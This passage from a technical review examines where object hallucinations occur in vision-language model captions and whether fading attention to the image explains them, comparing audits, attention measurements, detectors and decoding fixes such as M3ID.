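The generic label is a catch-all for several kinds of sentence. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B captioned a picture of an old arcade racing game next to a change machine. The caption ended with filler about "a nostalgic moment of arcade gaming". It also mentioned a label reading "$.75 TO PLAY", a correct detail that the reference leaves out. Both would normally count as generic.

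Errors can also be labeled generic. The same caption misreads the change machine as accepting "$1.50", but the reference does not mention any amount, so no claim contradicts it. Invented objects can be labeled generic for the same reason. The backpack in the frisbee example counts as contradicted only because the reference describes the bench as empty, and a backpack on the grass would be generic.

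Two volunteers classified about 100 generic sentences from the last quarters of Qwen3-VL-4B's captions. They judged 88 percent to be filler, 8 percent to be correct details missing from the reference, and 4 percent to be wrong. This suggests that the generic sentences late in this model's captions are mostly just vague. LLaVA-1.5's captions have a far larger share of generic sentences at the end, and the volunteers did not check them, so more of that model's errors could be hidden among those sentences.

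Repetition may add to the generic share. The verifier returns one quotation per claim, so if a caption states a fact early and repeats it in the closing sentences, the repetition may not match any quotation. The repeated text would add no information, but it would still be a concrete statement.

### Checking sentences against the picture

A more direct method is to have people compare each sentence with the picture, without any reference. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalDec-Bench* for about 93,000 sentences by ten captioning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. Annotators marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. The researchers rechecked 539 labels and found 97 percent correct.

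The first sentence had the fewest errors. Errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences and became less common after the sixth. Saito and colleagues suggest that the first sentence usually gives an overview, the next ones add details, and the last ones are often closing remarks. This broadly matches the pattern Hu and colleagues found, with different pictures, mostly different models and no reference that could leave things out.

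The drop after the sixth sentence is less certain than the low rate at the start. Captions averaged about seven sentences, so the data for later positions come only from longer captions. Saito and colleagues also excluded sentences that annotators could not judge, for instance because an object was too small to recognise. If such sentences tend to come late, the measured error rate there would be too low.

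The two audits disagree about how common errors are. In Saito and colleagues' data, 6.5 percent of GPT-5's sentences and 11.2 percent of those from an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were incorrect. Hu and colleagues report contradicted shares of 38 to 46 percent in every quarter for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Weights and differences between the pictures may explain part of this gap, but the gap is large enough that the pattern across quarters is probably more trustworthy than the rates.

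Saito and colleagues also found that two VLMs used as judges, GPT-4o and Llama-4, favored sentences from the beginning of a caption. When scoring single sentences for correctness, both models gave these higher scores whether they were right or wrong, even though the models were not told where the sentences came from. An audit that relies on such a judge could miss early errors and exaggerate the rise in hallucination with length. Hu and colleagues' verifier is not given the image, so this result does not apply to it directly.

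### Attribute and relation errors

Attribute errors were the most common type for many of the models that Saito and colleagues tested. They report error types and positions separately, so their results do not show whether, for example, wrong colours become more frequent later in a caption while wrong objects do not.

The type of error also depends heavily on the type of image. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators correct 1,000 captions by Gemini-3-Pro and used the corrections to mark the exact words that were wrong. The errors were mostly in spatial relations for film frames and posters, misread text for screenshots and charts, and wrong colours and misidentified objects for nature photographs.

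| Type of picture | Average length in words | Captions with an error | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs | 148 | 26% | 0.23 |
| Charts | 197 | 41% | 0.49 |
| Screenshots | 196 | 68% | 0.70 |
| Film frames | 214 | 88% | 1.43 |
| Posters | 257 | 90% | 1.12 |

The last column is calculated from the number of errors that Wang and colleagues marked. Types of picture with longer captions generally have more errors per word, but length can't be the main reason. Chart and screenshot captions are almost equally long, yet screenshot captions have over 40 percent more errors per word. Pooling the five types would therefore show a link between length and errors that comes largely from differences between the types of picture.

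Hu and colleagues come closest to measuring how errors about attributes and relations vary with position in a caption. The claims they check include both types, weighted more heavily than objects, and contradictions peak in the middle of the caption. They attribute the peak to models adding finer details there. However, their published rates combine all types of claim, so the peak could also come from misnamed objects.

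### Small things late, errors early in each phrase

Some of the rise after the opening may come from what models describe later in a caption. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) matched the objects in captions of 500 pictures to outlines that people had drawn around them. Objects mentioned later were smaller on average. This covers only real objects, since invented ones have no outline, but it supports the suspicion that late mentions are harder to get right.

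Small objects also cause errors in CHAIR. Feng and colleagues inspected the hallucinations CHAIR flagged in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO images and judged over 55 percent of them to be false alarms. They attribute these to two known weaknesses: CHAIR matches words without context (as in "passenger" seats), and its reference sets leave out small things such as a traffic light. Both problems should be worse in detailed captions. If they are also worse late in a caption, part of the rise in the object counts is measurement error.

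Errors also follow a pattern within short segments of a caption. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used punctuation, conjunctions and a grammar program to divide LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO pictures into such segments. The share of hallucinated words was highest at the start of a segment. They suggest this is because the model has to pick something new to describe and connect it with the picture.

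Grammar is a simpler possible explanation. The reported rate is the share of all words at a given point that are hallucinated, and under CHAIR only object words can count as hallucinated. In a segment such as "and a backpack lies on a bench", an object word comes almost immediately. If many segments are built like this, errors would peak at the start even if every object word were equally likely to be hallucinated. Dividing the number of hallucinated words at each point by the number of object words there would separate the two explanations.

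From one segment to the next, the hallucination rate rose by an average of 0.35 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues calculate this by averaging the changes between neighbouring segments:

average change = (rate in last segment − rate in first segment) / (number of segments − 1)

All the rates in between cancel out, so a steady rise and a peak in the middle could give the same result. This figure can't show which is right.

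### Whether the audits conflict with the object counts

The results for LLaVA-1.5 look contradictory at first. In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, the share of object mentions that were hallucinated more than quadrupled from the first sentence to the fourth and later ones. In Hu and colleagues' audit, the model's captions contradicted the reference less in their last quarter than in their first.

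Most of this difference comes from what the rates are divided by. CHAIRi divides errors by object mentions, so a sentence about a relaxed mood does not affect it. Hu and colleagues divide by all sentences, so the same sentence lowers the contradicted share. To make the two more comparable, one can leave out the generic sentences:

contradicted share of checkable text = contradicted / (supported + contradicted)

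| Model | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 48% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 49% | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 38% | 44% | 46% | 48% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37% | 48% | 44% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 65% | 74% | 70% |

Calculated this way from the published rates, the error rate for checkable statements is 5 to 28 points higher in the last quarter than in the first for all six models, although the models make fewer such statements at the end. In four of the models, the error rate is highest in the last quarter. Most of the increase happens between the first and second quarters. The later differences are small, and the published rates do not show whether they are statistically significant.

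The remaining differences make an exact comparison impossible. Hu and colleagues count an error only if the caption contradicts the reference, so they can miss invented objects that CHAIR would count. The COCO captions are also much shorter.

The same sentence number also marks a different relative position in short and long captions. The fourth sentence is the last quarter of a four-sentence caption but falls in the first quarter of a 20-sentence caption. An error rate that peaks at the fourth sentence could therefore look like a late rise in short captions and an early one in long captions.

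The generic endings could also explain why models might use the image less as they write. A sentence about the mood of a scene needs little information from the picture. If a model's attention to the image falls near the end of a caption, this may be because it is writing such sentences, and the fall need not cause errors.

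## Attention to the image as the caption grows

According to the usual explanation for late hallucinations, each new text token competes with the image for a fixed total of attention. As the image's share falls, the model gets less information from the image and relies more on its own text, until it names something that fits the text but isn't in the image.

The first part of this account, that the image's share of attention falls as the caption grows, is mostly arithmetic, and measurements agree with it. The second part, that this fall causes hallucinations, is much harder to show, and several results from 2026 complicate it.

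### How added text dilutes attention

Suppose that every token has the same attention score. The image's share of attention then falls as the caption grows, because more tokens share the same total. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so with 50 text tokens the image gets 576 / (576 + 50), or 92 percent of the attention. With 450 text tokens it gets 576 / (576 + 450), or 56 percent, even though the scores of the image tokens have not changed.

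In a real model the scores differ, and a text token can get far more weight than an image token. The last column of the table shows a second toy case where each text token gets ten times the weight of an image token.

| Text tokens | Image share, all tokens equal | Image share, text tokens weighted ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 54% |
| 150 | 79% | 28% |
| 450 | 56% | 11% |

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, give the general form. Softmax takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If V is the sum over the image tokens and T(t) is the sum over t text tokens, then:

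image share = V / (V + T(t))

The number of image tokens is fixed and their scores have an upper limit, so V cannot exceed some ceiling β. If the average text token contributes at least μ, then T(t) is at least μt, and the image share is at most β / (β + μt). Once μt is much larger than β, doubling the length of the text roughly halves this limit.

Huang and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3-VL-8B by asking for extremely detailed descriptions, as if for a painter who could not see the picture. The image's share of attention fell roughly in proportion to 1/t until it levelled off, when the text had nearly 100 times as much weight as the image. If all tokens had equal scores, that ratio would require nearly 100 text tokens for every image token, so the text tokens must have had much higher scores on average.

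The model can retain information about the image even as the share of its attention on the image falls. To name a dog, it may need only the few patches that show the dog, and these can keep a high weight while hundreds of others lose theirs. The text tokens also carry some information about the image, because the model was attending to the image when it produced them. When the model attends to the word "dog", it may therefore be using the image indirectly.

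### Falling attention in real captions

*Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) is an early source of the fading account. It measured how LLaVA divided its attention as its answers grew, and found that image tokens received little attention even though they made up most of the input. It also reported that models often produced the same hallucinated object when given only the preceding text, which it called "text inertia". Its remedy raises the attention scores of all the image tokens.

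Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, tracked attention across 3,000 LLaVA-1.5 captions. In the unmodified model, the image's share of attention fell sharply as the captions grew; the title refers to their remedy. They argue that the added text tokens can't be the only reason for the fall, because the image tokens still far outnumber them. That argument works only if text and image tokens have similar weights. In the second toy case above, the image's share drops from 54 to 11 percent even though the image tokens outnumber the text tokens throughout and no score changes. Dilution alone could therefore explain a sharp fall.

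Attention to the image also depends on the kind of word being written. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found that after the first one or two layers of LLaVA-1.5, words that do not name objects attend very little to the image. Many captions end with vague text that names few objects, which could explain part of the fall in attention when it is averaged over all words.

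Other measurements link low attention to errors. In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) summed each generated token's attention to the image and averaged it over layers. This measure fell as the text grew in all the models they tested. Hallucinated tokens clustered late in the text and were markedly more common in the lowest 30 percent of attention values than in the rest. Because low attention and late position occur together, this result does not show which of them predicts the errors.

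*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) uses attention scores from before softmax, averaged over all image tokens and all attention heads in a layer. (A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel, each with its own queries and keys.) Each of these raw scores depends only on the current position and one image token, so adding text tokens does not automatically dilute it. The researchers sorted about 3,000 object mentions from 500 LLaVA-1.5 captions into nine equal groups by this average. About 28 percent of the mentions in the lowest-scoring group were hallucinated, compared with 9 to 12 percent in the groups with higher scores.

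This is some of the best evidence for the fading account, because it suggests that hallucinated objects match the image less well, not just that more text surrounds them. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a low raw score for the image may have no effect if the scores for the text are equally low. Jana and colleagues also did not compare mentions at the same position. If raw scores fall over a caption for any reason, the lowest-scoring group will contain mostly late mentions, which are more often wrong anyway.

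### Comparing objects at the same position

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, used ordinary attention weights to check a claim in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) that models attend more to the image when generating correct object words than hallucinated ones. They took captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B generated for 5,000 COCO pictures and averaged each object word's attention over layers 5 to 18, all heads, and the 20 image patches with the most weight.

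Across all mentions, hallucinated objects had less attention to the image than correct ones. This pattern disappeared when Zohrabi and colleagues compared mentions at the same token position. Attention to the image fell with position for both kinds of object, and at most positions hallucinated objects had as much of it as correct ones, or more.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens when the groups have different mixes of cases, as the invented figures below show. At each position, the model attends slightly more to the image when it names a hallucinated object than when it names a real one.

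| Position | Correct objects | Average attention | Hallucinated objects | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 800 | 30% | 20 | 32% |
| Late | 200 | 10% | 80 | 12% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 26% | 100 | 16% |

The order reverses in the last row because the combined averages mainly reflect when the objects appear. Most of the correct objects come early, when attention to the image is high for all objects, and most of the hallucinated ones come late, when it is low.

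The same figures also reproduce the kind of pattern that Li and colleagues and Jana and colleagues found. The 280 late mentions have the lowest attention, and 80 of them, or 29 percent, are hallucinated, compared with 2 percent of the 820 early mentions. Hallucinations are most common where attention is lowest, even though hallucinated objects have more attention than correct ones at any given position.

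Separately, the model attends to the image less when it names an object again than when it first names it. Captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, so the correct mentions at a given position include more repetitions, which lowers their average attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

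In LLaVA-1.5-7B, total attention to the image is mostly no lower for hallucinated objects than for real objects first named at the same point in a caption. This counts against the simplest version of the fading account, in which low total attention to the image makes an object more likely to be hallucinated.

The results do not fully refute this account, though. According to it, the decline in attention over the caption causes the errors, but comparing mentions at the same position controls for that decline. Perhaps attention falls equally for every object, but the fall makes only small or blurred ones unrecognisable. Correct and hallucinated objects at the same position would then receive equal attention, even though the fall had caused the errors. To test this, researchers would have to change the amount of attention while keeping the object and position the same.

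### What the attended parts of the image contain

Wang, Yang and colleagues also compared the amount of attention for correct and hallucinated objects, using 500 COCO pictures and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They found that object words attend mostly to text in layers 3 to 19 and mostly to the image in layers 20 to 27. In these later layers, the amount of attention to the image was similar for correct and hallucinated objects, and was concentrated on particular regions for both.

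Zohrabi and colleagues found that for first mentions of objects, attention to the image fell quickly with position in the first ten layers and stayed fairly stable in the last ten. In the last ten, the model sometimes attended more to the image when naming hallucinated objects than when naming correct ones. This comparison did not hold position fixed, but position may matter less in those layers. The choice of layers may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

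The attended regions did differ in content between correctly named and hallucinated objects. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes a token's vector from inside the model and converts it into word probabilities using the model's final step. The most probable word roughly indicates what the vector represents. When the model correctly named a suitcase, the most attended image patches yielded word pieces such as "suit" and "lug" (as in "luggage"). When it hallucinated a cell phone, the attention fell on a blurry patch of ground, which did not yield "phone" or anything similar.

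The researchers then covered the patches that received the most attention and had the model describe the picture again. In about two thirds of the cases, the hallucinated object disappeared from the description. They attribute these errors to visual uncertainty, such as when the model mistakes a round, ceramic-looking area for a bowl. In the other third, the model still named the object and its attention moved elsewhere. They attribute these errors to expectations from context, such as that a kitchen will contain a microwave.

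The two-to-one ratio is a rough estimate because covering part of a picture can change the wording of the whole caption, so some objects may have disappeared from the caption for reasons unrelated to the covered patches. Still, the ratio suggests that many hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5 are misreadings of something in the image. More attention to the same unclear patch would not necessarily correct them.

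Other measurements also suggest that the location of attention matters. Li and colleagues found that attention was more spread out over the image for hallucinated objects than for correct ones. Jung and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 attended mostly to the relevant parts of the picture early in a caption, then shifted towards irrelevant patches, often the same few each time. If this drift is common, a model could use the image less well even if its total attention to the image stayed constant. The evidence for the drift is visual inspection of attention maps, and neither study separated the effect from position.

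### Detectors that mostly measure position

If attention totals mainly reflect position, detectors built on them should too. One such detector, from *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025), adds up the attention from an object word to all earlier words of the caption and treats a high total as a sign of hallucination. It had an AUROC of 84.2 on COCO captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues interpret high totals as a sign that the model is ignoring the image and inferring new objects from its own text.

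Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *AdaIAT*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Across 22,015 correct and 9,473 hallucinated object tokens from the same model, the correct ones attended more to the earlier text, typically 1.5 to 2.5 times as much in layers 5 to 18. The difference is that they divided the attention by the number of earlier words.

Position alone could produce both results. Suppose the 21st word of a caption gives 20 percent of its attention to the 20 words before it, and the 101st word gives 40 percent to the 100 words before it. The later word has the higher total (40 against 20 percent) but the lower average (0.4 against 1 percent per word). Hallucinated objects tend to come late, so they will tend to have higher totals and lower averages even if the model treats them the same way as correct ones.

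Chen and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the captions. They took objects from the fifth sentence or later in captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B and recalculated each detector's score in two ways. In the first, they removed all the sentences before the one with the object, which takes away the earlier content and also moves the object forward. In the second, they replaced those sentences with text that fits the task but says nothing about the picture, which takes away the content and leaves the position almost unchanged. The difference between the two results gives the part that comes from position:

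share due to position = (drop after removal − drop after replacement) / drop after removal

For example, if the score falls by 1.00 after removal and by 0.07 after replacement, position accounts for 93 percent of the drop.

Chen and colleagues report that figure for SVAR, a detector that adds up attention to the image and treats a low total as a sign of hallucination. The figure was 98 percent for the detector of Hoang-Xuan and colleagues. Two detectors that compare the vectors of words and image patches depended less on position, at about 67 and 20 percent.

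In another test, the researchers kept the original captions but gave the model a blank grey image. A detector that relies on the picture's content should then fail. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two attention-based detectors worked almost as well as before, while the other five fell to around chance. This model's attention totals therefore depend mainly on how much text comes before a word, and very little on whether the picture contains the object.

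The removal test also confirms dilution directly, since attention to the image recovers when text is removed, almost regardless of what the text was about. Chen and colleagues measured the detectors' scores for objects that were already in the captions, so the test does not show whether the model would have been less likely to name those objects after a shorter text.

The results are strongest for the LLaVA-1.5 models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, SVAR had an AUROC 4 to 5 points higher than token position alone. Chen and colleagues also found that in some models a detector can respond to both position and the image. In the three newer models, total attention to the image may contain some information about hallucination that position does not.

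### Particular heads and layers

A better version of the fading account is consistent with most of these results. Averages over many heads may hide a loss of attention to the image in the few that matter for recognising objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of its 32 layers), and many of them probably have little to do with finding objects in the image.

Zohrabi and colleagues' own detector provides evidence that attention in individual heads adds a lot to what position and repetition can predict. For each head, the detector uses the average and spread of attention over the top image patches, measured when the model writes the object word and again one token later. It combines these 4,096 numbers with word probabilities, position and repetition, and has an AUROC of 93.5 on LLaVA-1.5. The AUROC fell to 82.8 when the researchers replaced the attention numbers with random noise,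 and it was 81.7 with only position and repetition.

The main part of the detector still had an AUROC of 87.7 when it was trained and tested on data balanced so that position no longer helped. The full detector was much less accurate on the least typical cases, which were hallucinated objects at positions 10 to 30 and correct ones at positions 110 to 130. It was right on 62.3 percent of these, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

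In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also argue for looking at particular heads. They found no statistically significant reduction in total attention to the image for hallucinated outputs. They then looked for heads that attended heavily to the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before the user's request, while spreading their attention to the image widely. A score based on these two properties distinguished outputs with hallucinations from those without, with an AUROC of about 82. If they are right, the fixed instructions are part of what draws attention away from the image, and because these do not grow with the caption, this would be a different problem from dilution by the model's own words.

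Some researchers have changed the activity of attention heads to test whether they cause errors, which prediction alone can't show. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, ranked heads by how much their attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words. They then switched off the top-ranked heads and measured how the probability of those words changed, which narrowed the set to 32. A small trained add-on and a control that acts as the model writes, both limited to these heads, reduced CHAIRs from 37 to 23 percent and CHAIRi from 15.6 to 9.6 percent on 400 COCO pictures.

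Recall also fell, from 78 to 70 percent, so some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. Even so, changing about 3 percent of the heads had a large effect on hallucination, which supports the idea that a drop in attention can matter in particular heads. The result does not show that the drop grows with caption length, or that it explains why errors come late.

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses path patching, a more controlled method. The researchers gave a model text that conflicted with the image and measured how strongly it favoured the hallucinated answer over the correct one. They then replaced the output of one attention head with its output from a run without the conflict. Some heads pushed the model towards the hallucinated answer and others pushed it away. The answers were short and concerned a single object,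 so the same heads may not be responsible for errors late in a long description.

### From attention weights to causes

Many researchers have tried to show that fading attention causes hallucinations by raising attention to the image and checking whether errors decrease, which they often do. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) argues that raising the image's share of attention lowers the share of everything else, so the benefit could come from less attention to the system prompt or to the earlier text. The paper also points out that this research usually assumes the model attends too little to the image, without measuring the shortfall.

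Zhong and colleagues' method makes it especially clear that reducing errors by raising attention doesn't prove the model attended too little before. The method raises attention to the text that the model has already written, which should make hallucination worse if the model relies too much on its own words. Instead, CHAIRs fell by 35.8 percent and CHAIRi by 37.1 percent relative to the original rates on LLaVA-1.5. They explain that the earlier text contains a condensed version of the relevant visual information, which may or may not be right. But if fewer errors were enough to prove a shortage of attention, LLaVA-1.5 would attend too little to both the image and its own text.

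A more basic limit is that an attention weight gives only a vector's proportion in the mixture a head passes on, so a patch with a high weight may contribute almost nothing useful. Liu and colleagues note that the marker at the start of the input receives a lot of attention despite having little meaning, and Zohrabi and colleagues suggest that some image patches attract attention in the same way. Later layers can also leave a head's contribution unused or reverse it.

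Attention weights are good evidence of where a model takes information from, and they clearly show that the image's share falls as the text grows. The weights of individual heads can also help predict which objects in the caption are wrong. But the total weight on the image is weak evidence of whether the model has recognised an object, and the fall in that weight cannot by itself explain the errors late in the caption. Changing or removing the image and checking whether a prediction changes is a more direct way to measure how much that prediction depends on the image.

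## Predictions with and without the image

Researchers measure how much an image affects the next word by running a model twice on the same text, once with the image and once without it, and comparing the two predictions. If they match, the language prior alone would have led to the same word. Attention weights don't measure this effect directly.

In both runs, the text is a caption that the model wrote while it had the image, cut off just before the word of interest. Some researchers remove the image tokens for the second run. Others replace the picture with noise or plain grey, which keeps the input in its usual format but gives the model a very unusual image.

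### Measuring the difference

Each run gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Call these probabilities p with the image and q without it. Two common measures of the distance between them are:

KL divergence = sum of p × ln(p / q)

Hellinger distance = √(½ × sum of (√p − √q)²)

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary, and both measures are 0 when the predictions are identical. The Hellinger distance is never more than 1, while the KL divergence has no upper limit.

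Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the model is writing the frisbee caption from the first section. The table gives invented probabilities with and without the image.

| Text so far | frisbee | ball | backpack | KL divergence | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man throws a red" | 90% with, 30% without | 9% with, 65% without | 1% with, 5% without | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| "... The dog jumps for the frisbee, and a" | 15% with, 10% without | 25% with, 20% without | 60% with, 70% without | 0.02 | 0.08 |

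For the first row, the KL divergence is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.65) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05), or 0.79. In this row, the image changes the model's most likely word from "ball" to "frisbee". In the second row, the model would write "backpack" with or without the image, although the image contains no backpack.

### The origin of the decay claim

In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) used this test to argue that models gradually rely less on the image. They measured the Hellinger distance in captions that an early version of LLaVA wrote for COCO pictures. As the captions grew longer, the average distance fell and the number of hallucinated objects rose.

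They also recorded how highly the run without the image ranked the other run's first choice. After about 30 tokens, the average rank approached 1, so the two runs usually had the same first choice. They conclude that by then the model behaves, on average, as if it had no image. But the average can be close to 1 even when there are important exceptions. If the image changed the first choice at one position in ten, each time to the word ranked second without it, the average rank would be only 1.1.

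To describe the decay, Favero and colleagues treat the model's prediction as a mixture:

log p = γ × log p* + (1 − γ) × log q, where γ = e^(−λt)

t is the number of tokens written so far, and p* is the prediction of an imaginary model whose reliance on the image never weakens. The weight γ starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate set by λ. Fitting the measured distances gave λ = 0.016, and a search for the method's best setting gave 0.02. At λ = 0.02, γ halves about every 35 tokens.

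Solving the equation for p* gives the rule behind that method, M3ID (Multi-Modal Mutual Information Decoding):

log p* = log p + ((1 − γ) / γ) × (log p − log q)

The multiplier (1 − γ) / γ is 0 at the start, 0.8 after 30 tokens and 6.4 after 100. Late in a caption, M3ID therefore strongly favours words that the image makes more likely. It makes no correction when the model gives its first choice a probability of at least 30 percent, because many of these words, such as articles, can be predicted without the image.

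If the image's influence fades with position, a correction that grows with position should work better than a constant one. The table compares the two corrections on detailed captions, with all figures in percent.

| Model and method | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, no correction | 10.1 | 35.6 | 71.1 |
| LLaVA-7B, constant correction | 10.1 | 33.7 | 69.9 |
| LLaVA-7B, M3ID | 8.8 | 28.8 | 67.4 |
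| LLaVA-13B, no correction | 8.5 | 31.8 | 67.0 |
| LLaVA-13B, constant correction | 8.1 | 28.7 | 68.2 |
| LLaVA-13B, M3ID | 7.8 | 27.5 | 68.2 |

For the smaller model, M3ID produced fewer errors than the constant correction, but its descriptions also included fewer of the objects in the picture. For the larger model, the difference between the two methods was small relative to the variation between repeated runs. These results give limited support for a growing correction and do not show that the decay is exponential.

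The link between the falling distance and hallucination is also indirect. Both change with position, as attention does, and Favero and colleagues did not compare correct and hallucinated objects at the same position. They also did not adjust their count of hallucinated objects for the number of objects the captions name at each position.

### The first 13 tokens

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with KL divergence on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions about 24 images, and averaged the divergence at each of the first 13 tokens of the answers. The table groups the tokens after the first in fours.

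| Position in the answer | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| First token | 1.36 |
| Tokens 2 to 5 | 0.64 |
| Tokens 6 to 9 | 0.63 |
| Tokens 10 to 13 | 0.42 |

The average fell from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, but much of that drop comes right after the first token. From the second token on, the decline is smaller and uneven, with an average of 0.53 at the second token and 0.97 at the third. The first token may be a special case because a model without an image might open its answer quite differently, while at later tokens both runs have to continue the same opening.

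A description's first sentence is often longer than thirteen tokens, and most hallucinated objects come much later. Ren and colleagues also note that many of the words do not name objects, and suggest this may explain the unevenness. They treated a low divergence as a sign that hallucination was more likely, but did not count hallucinations at each position.

### Right and wrong answers to yes/no questions

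Another test by Ren and colleagues largely avoids the problem of position because the answers are only "yes" or "no". They used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a picture. The KL divergence averaged 1.20 when LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered wrongly. They conclude that the language prior influences the output more when the model hallucinates.

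However, in most of these wrong answers, the model probably missed an object rather than inventing one. Ren and colleagues report a precision of 92 percent and a recall of 73 percent for the same model on these questions, which implies that about four in five errors were "no" answers about objects that were in the picture.

The same problem affects their test of the vision encoder. They took questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and checked whether its encoder could match the picture to a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". The encoder was right 83 percent of the time, so they argue that hallucinations come mainly from the language model rather than poor vision. But the precision and recall in this test imply that about 82 percent of the objects were present, so always answering "yes" would have scored almost as well. The encoder was right about only about 15 percent of the absent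 objects, so it may be part of the problem when the model invents an object.

### True and false nouns

In *First Logit Boosting*, Ha, Baek and So (2026) studied three methods, including M3ID, that correct each prediction by comparing two runs. They measured how likely true and hallucinated nouns were at each position, given that a noun came next. With all three methods, true nouns became less likely and hallucinated nouns more likely as the caption grew.

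Ha and colleagues attribute this to the way most VLMs encode token order, which weakens attention between distant tokens. Another possible reason, as with the counts in finished captions, is that the model runs out of objects in the image to name. The measurement shows that the risk of error grows, but not whether the image affects the prediction less.

Their remedy uses the model's very first prediction, before it has written any text. The first word is usually something like "The" or "A", but the model still gives every noun a score (a logit, the number that softmax turns into a probability). In one example, objects in the picture generally had higher scores than hallucinated ones. First Logit Boosting stores all these scores and adds them to every later prediction with this weight:

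weight = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.05t))

The weight rises from 0 at the start to 0.19 after 20 tokens and levels off at 0.3. The method only considers words at least a tenth as probable as the model's first choice, to keep out words that make no sense at that point. It runs the model once per token, while M3ID runs it twice. On COCO and AMBER pictures, it reduced hallucination more than the three other methods for both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

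Some of this improvement may come from grammar. "The" has one of the highest stored scores, so adding the scores makes more sentences begin with "The". Ha and colleagues found that such sentences had much lower hallucination rates, and that nouns directly after "The" were in the picture more often than nouns after "A". They explain that "the" makes the model more likely to refer back to things it named earlier, when its predictions were more reliable.

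In the frisbee caption, for example, "The dog" repeats a correct object, while "a backpack" introduces a false one. Repeating correct objects lowers CHAIRi, so counting only first mentions would show how much of the improvement comes from repetition.

### Errors that persist without the image

Chen and colleagues also used their blank grey image to sort individual errors. They classed an error as language-based if the model still predicted the hallucinated object at the same point in its original caption, and as image-sensitive if the prediction changed.

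The image-sensitive group includes objects that the model misread in the picture, but it can also include objects whose predictions changed only because a grey image is so unusual. Chen and colleagues used the two groups to compare hallucination detectors, not to estimate how much each cause contributes.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, detectors that use internal signals had an AUPRC 12 to 24 percentage points higher on language-based errors than detectors that use only word probabilities. They had no consistent advantage on image-sensitive errors. Token position alone could also beat the word-probability detectors on language-based errors. This is consistent with such errors tending to come late, but it does not directly compare where the two types of error occur.

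The split covers only hallucinated objects, so it does not show how many correct objects the model would also predict without the image. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, examined both kinds. They replaced the picture with a very noisy version and calculated a score for each token:

image dependence = (p − q) / (the larger of p and q)

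Here p and q are the token's probabilities with the clean and the noisy picture. A token is image-positive if its score is 0.25 or more and image-negative if its score is below −0.25. Tokens in between are image-invariant, meaning the picture hardly affects their probabilities. With the invented probabilities above, the first "frisbee" scores (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90 = 0.67 and is image-positive. The hallucinated "backpack" scores (0.60 − 0.70) / 0.70 = −0.14 and is image-invariant.

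Shen and colleagues applied this to descriptions that a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote of 500 COCO pictures. Most hallucinated objects were image-invariant, but so were most correct ones. An object that the model would name without the image can therefore still be correct.

They also found that about 95 percent of hallucinations were within three tokens of an image-invariant token, while about half were that close to an image-positive token. This is weak evidence of a special link between hallucinations and image-invariant tokens, because image-invariant tokens are so common. Even if they made up only 40 percent of a caption and were scattered at random, about 95 percent of all tokens would have one among their six nearest neighbours.

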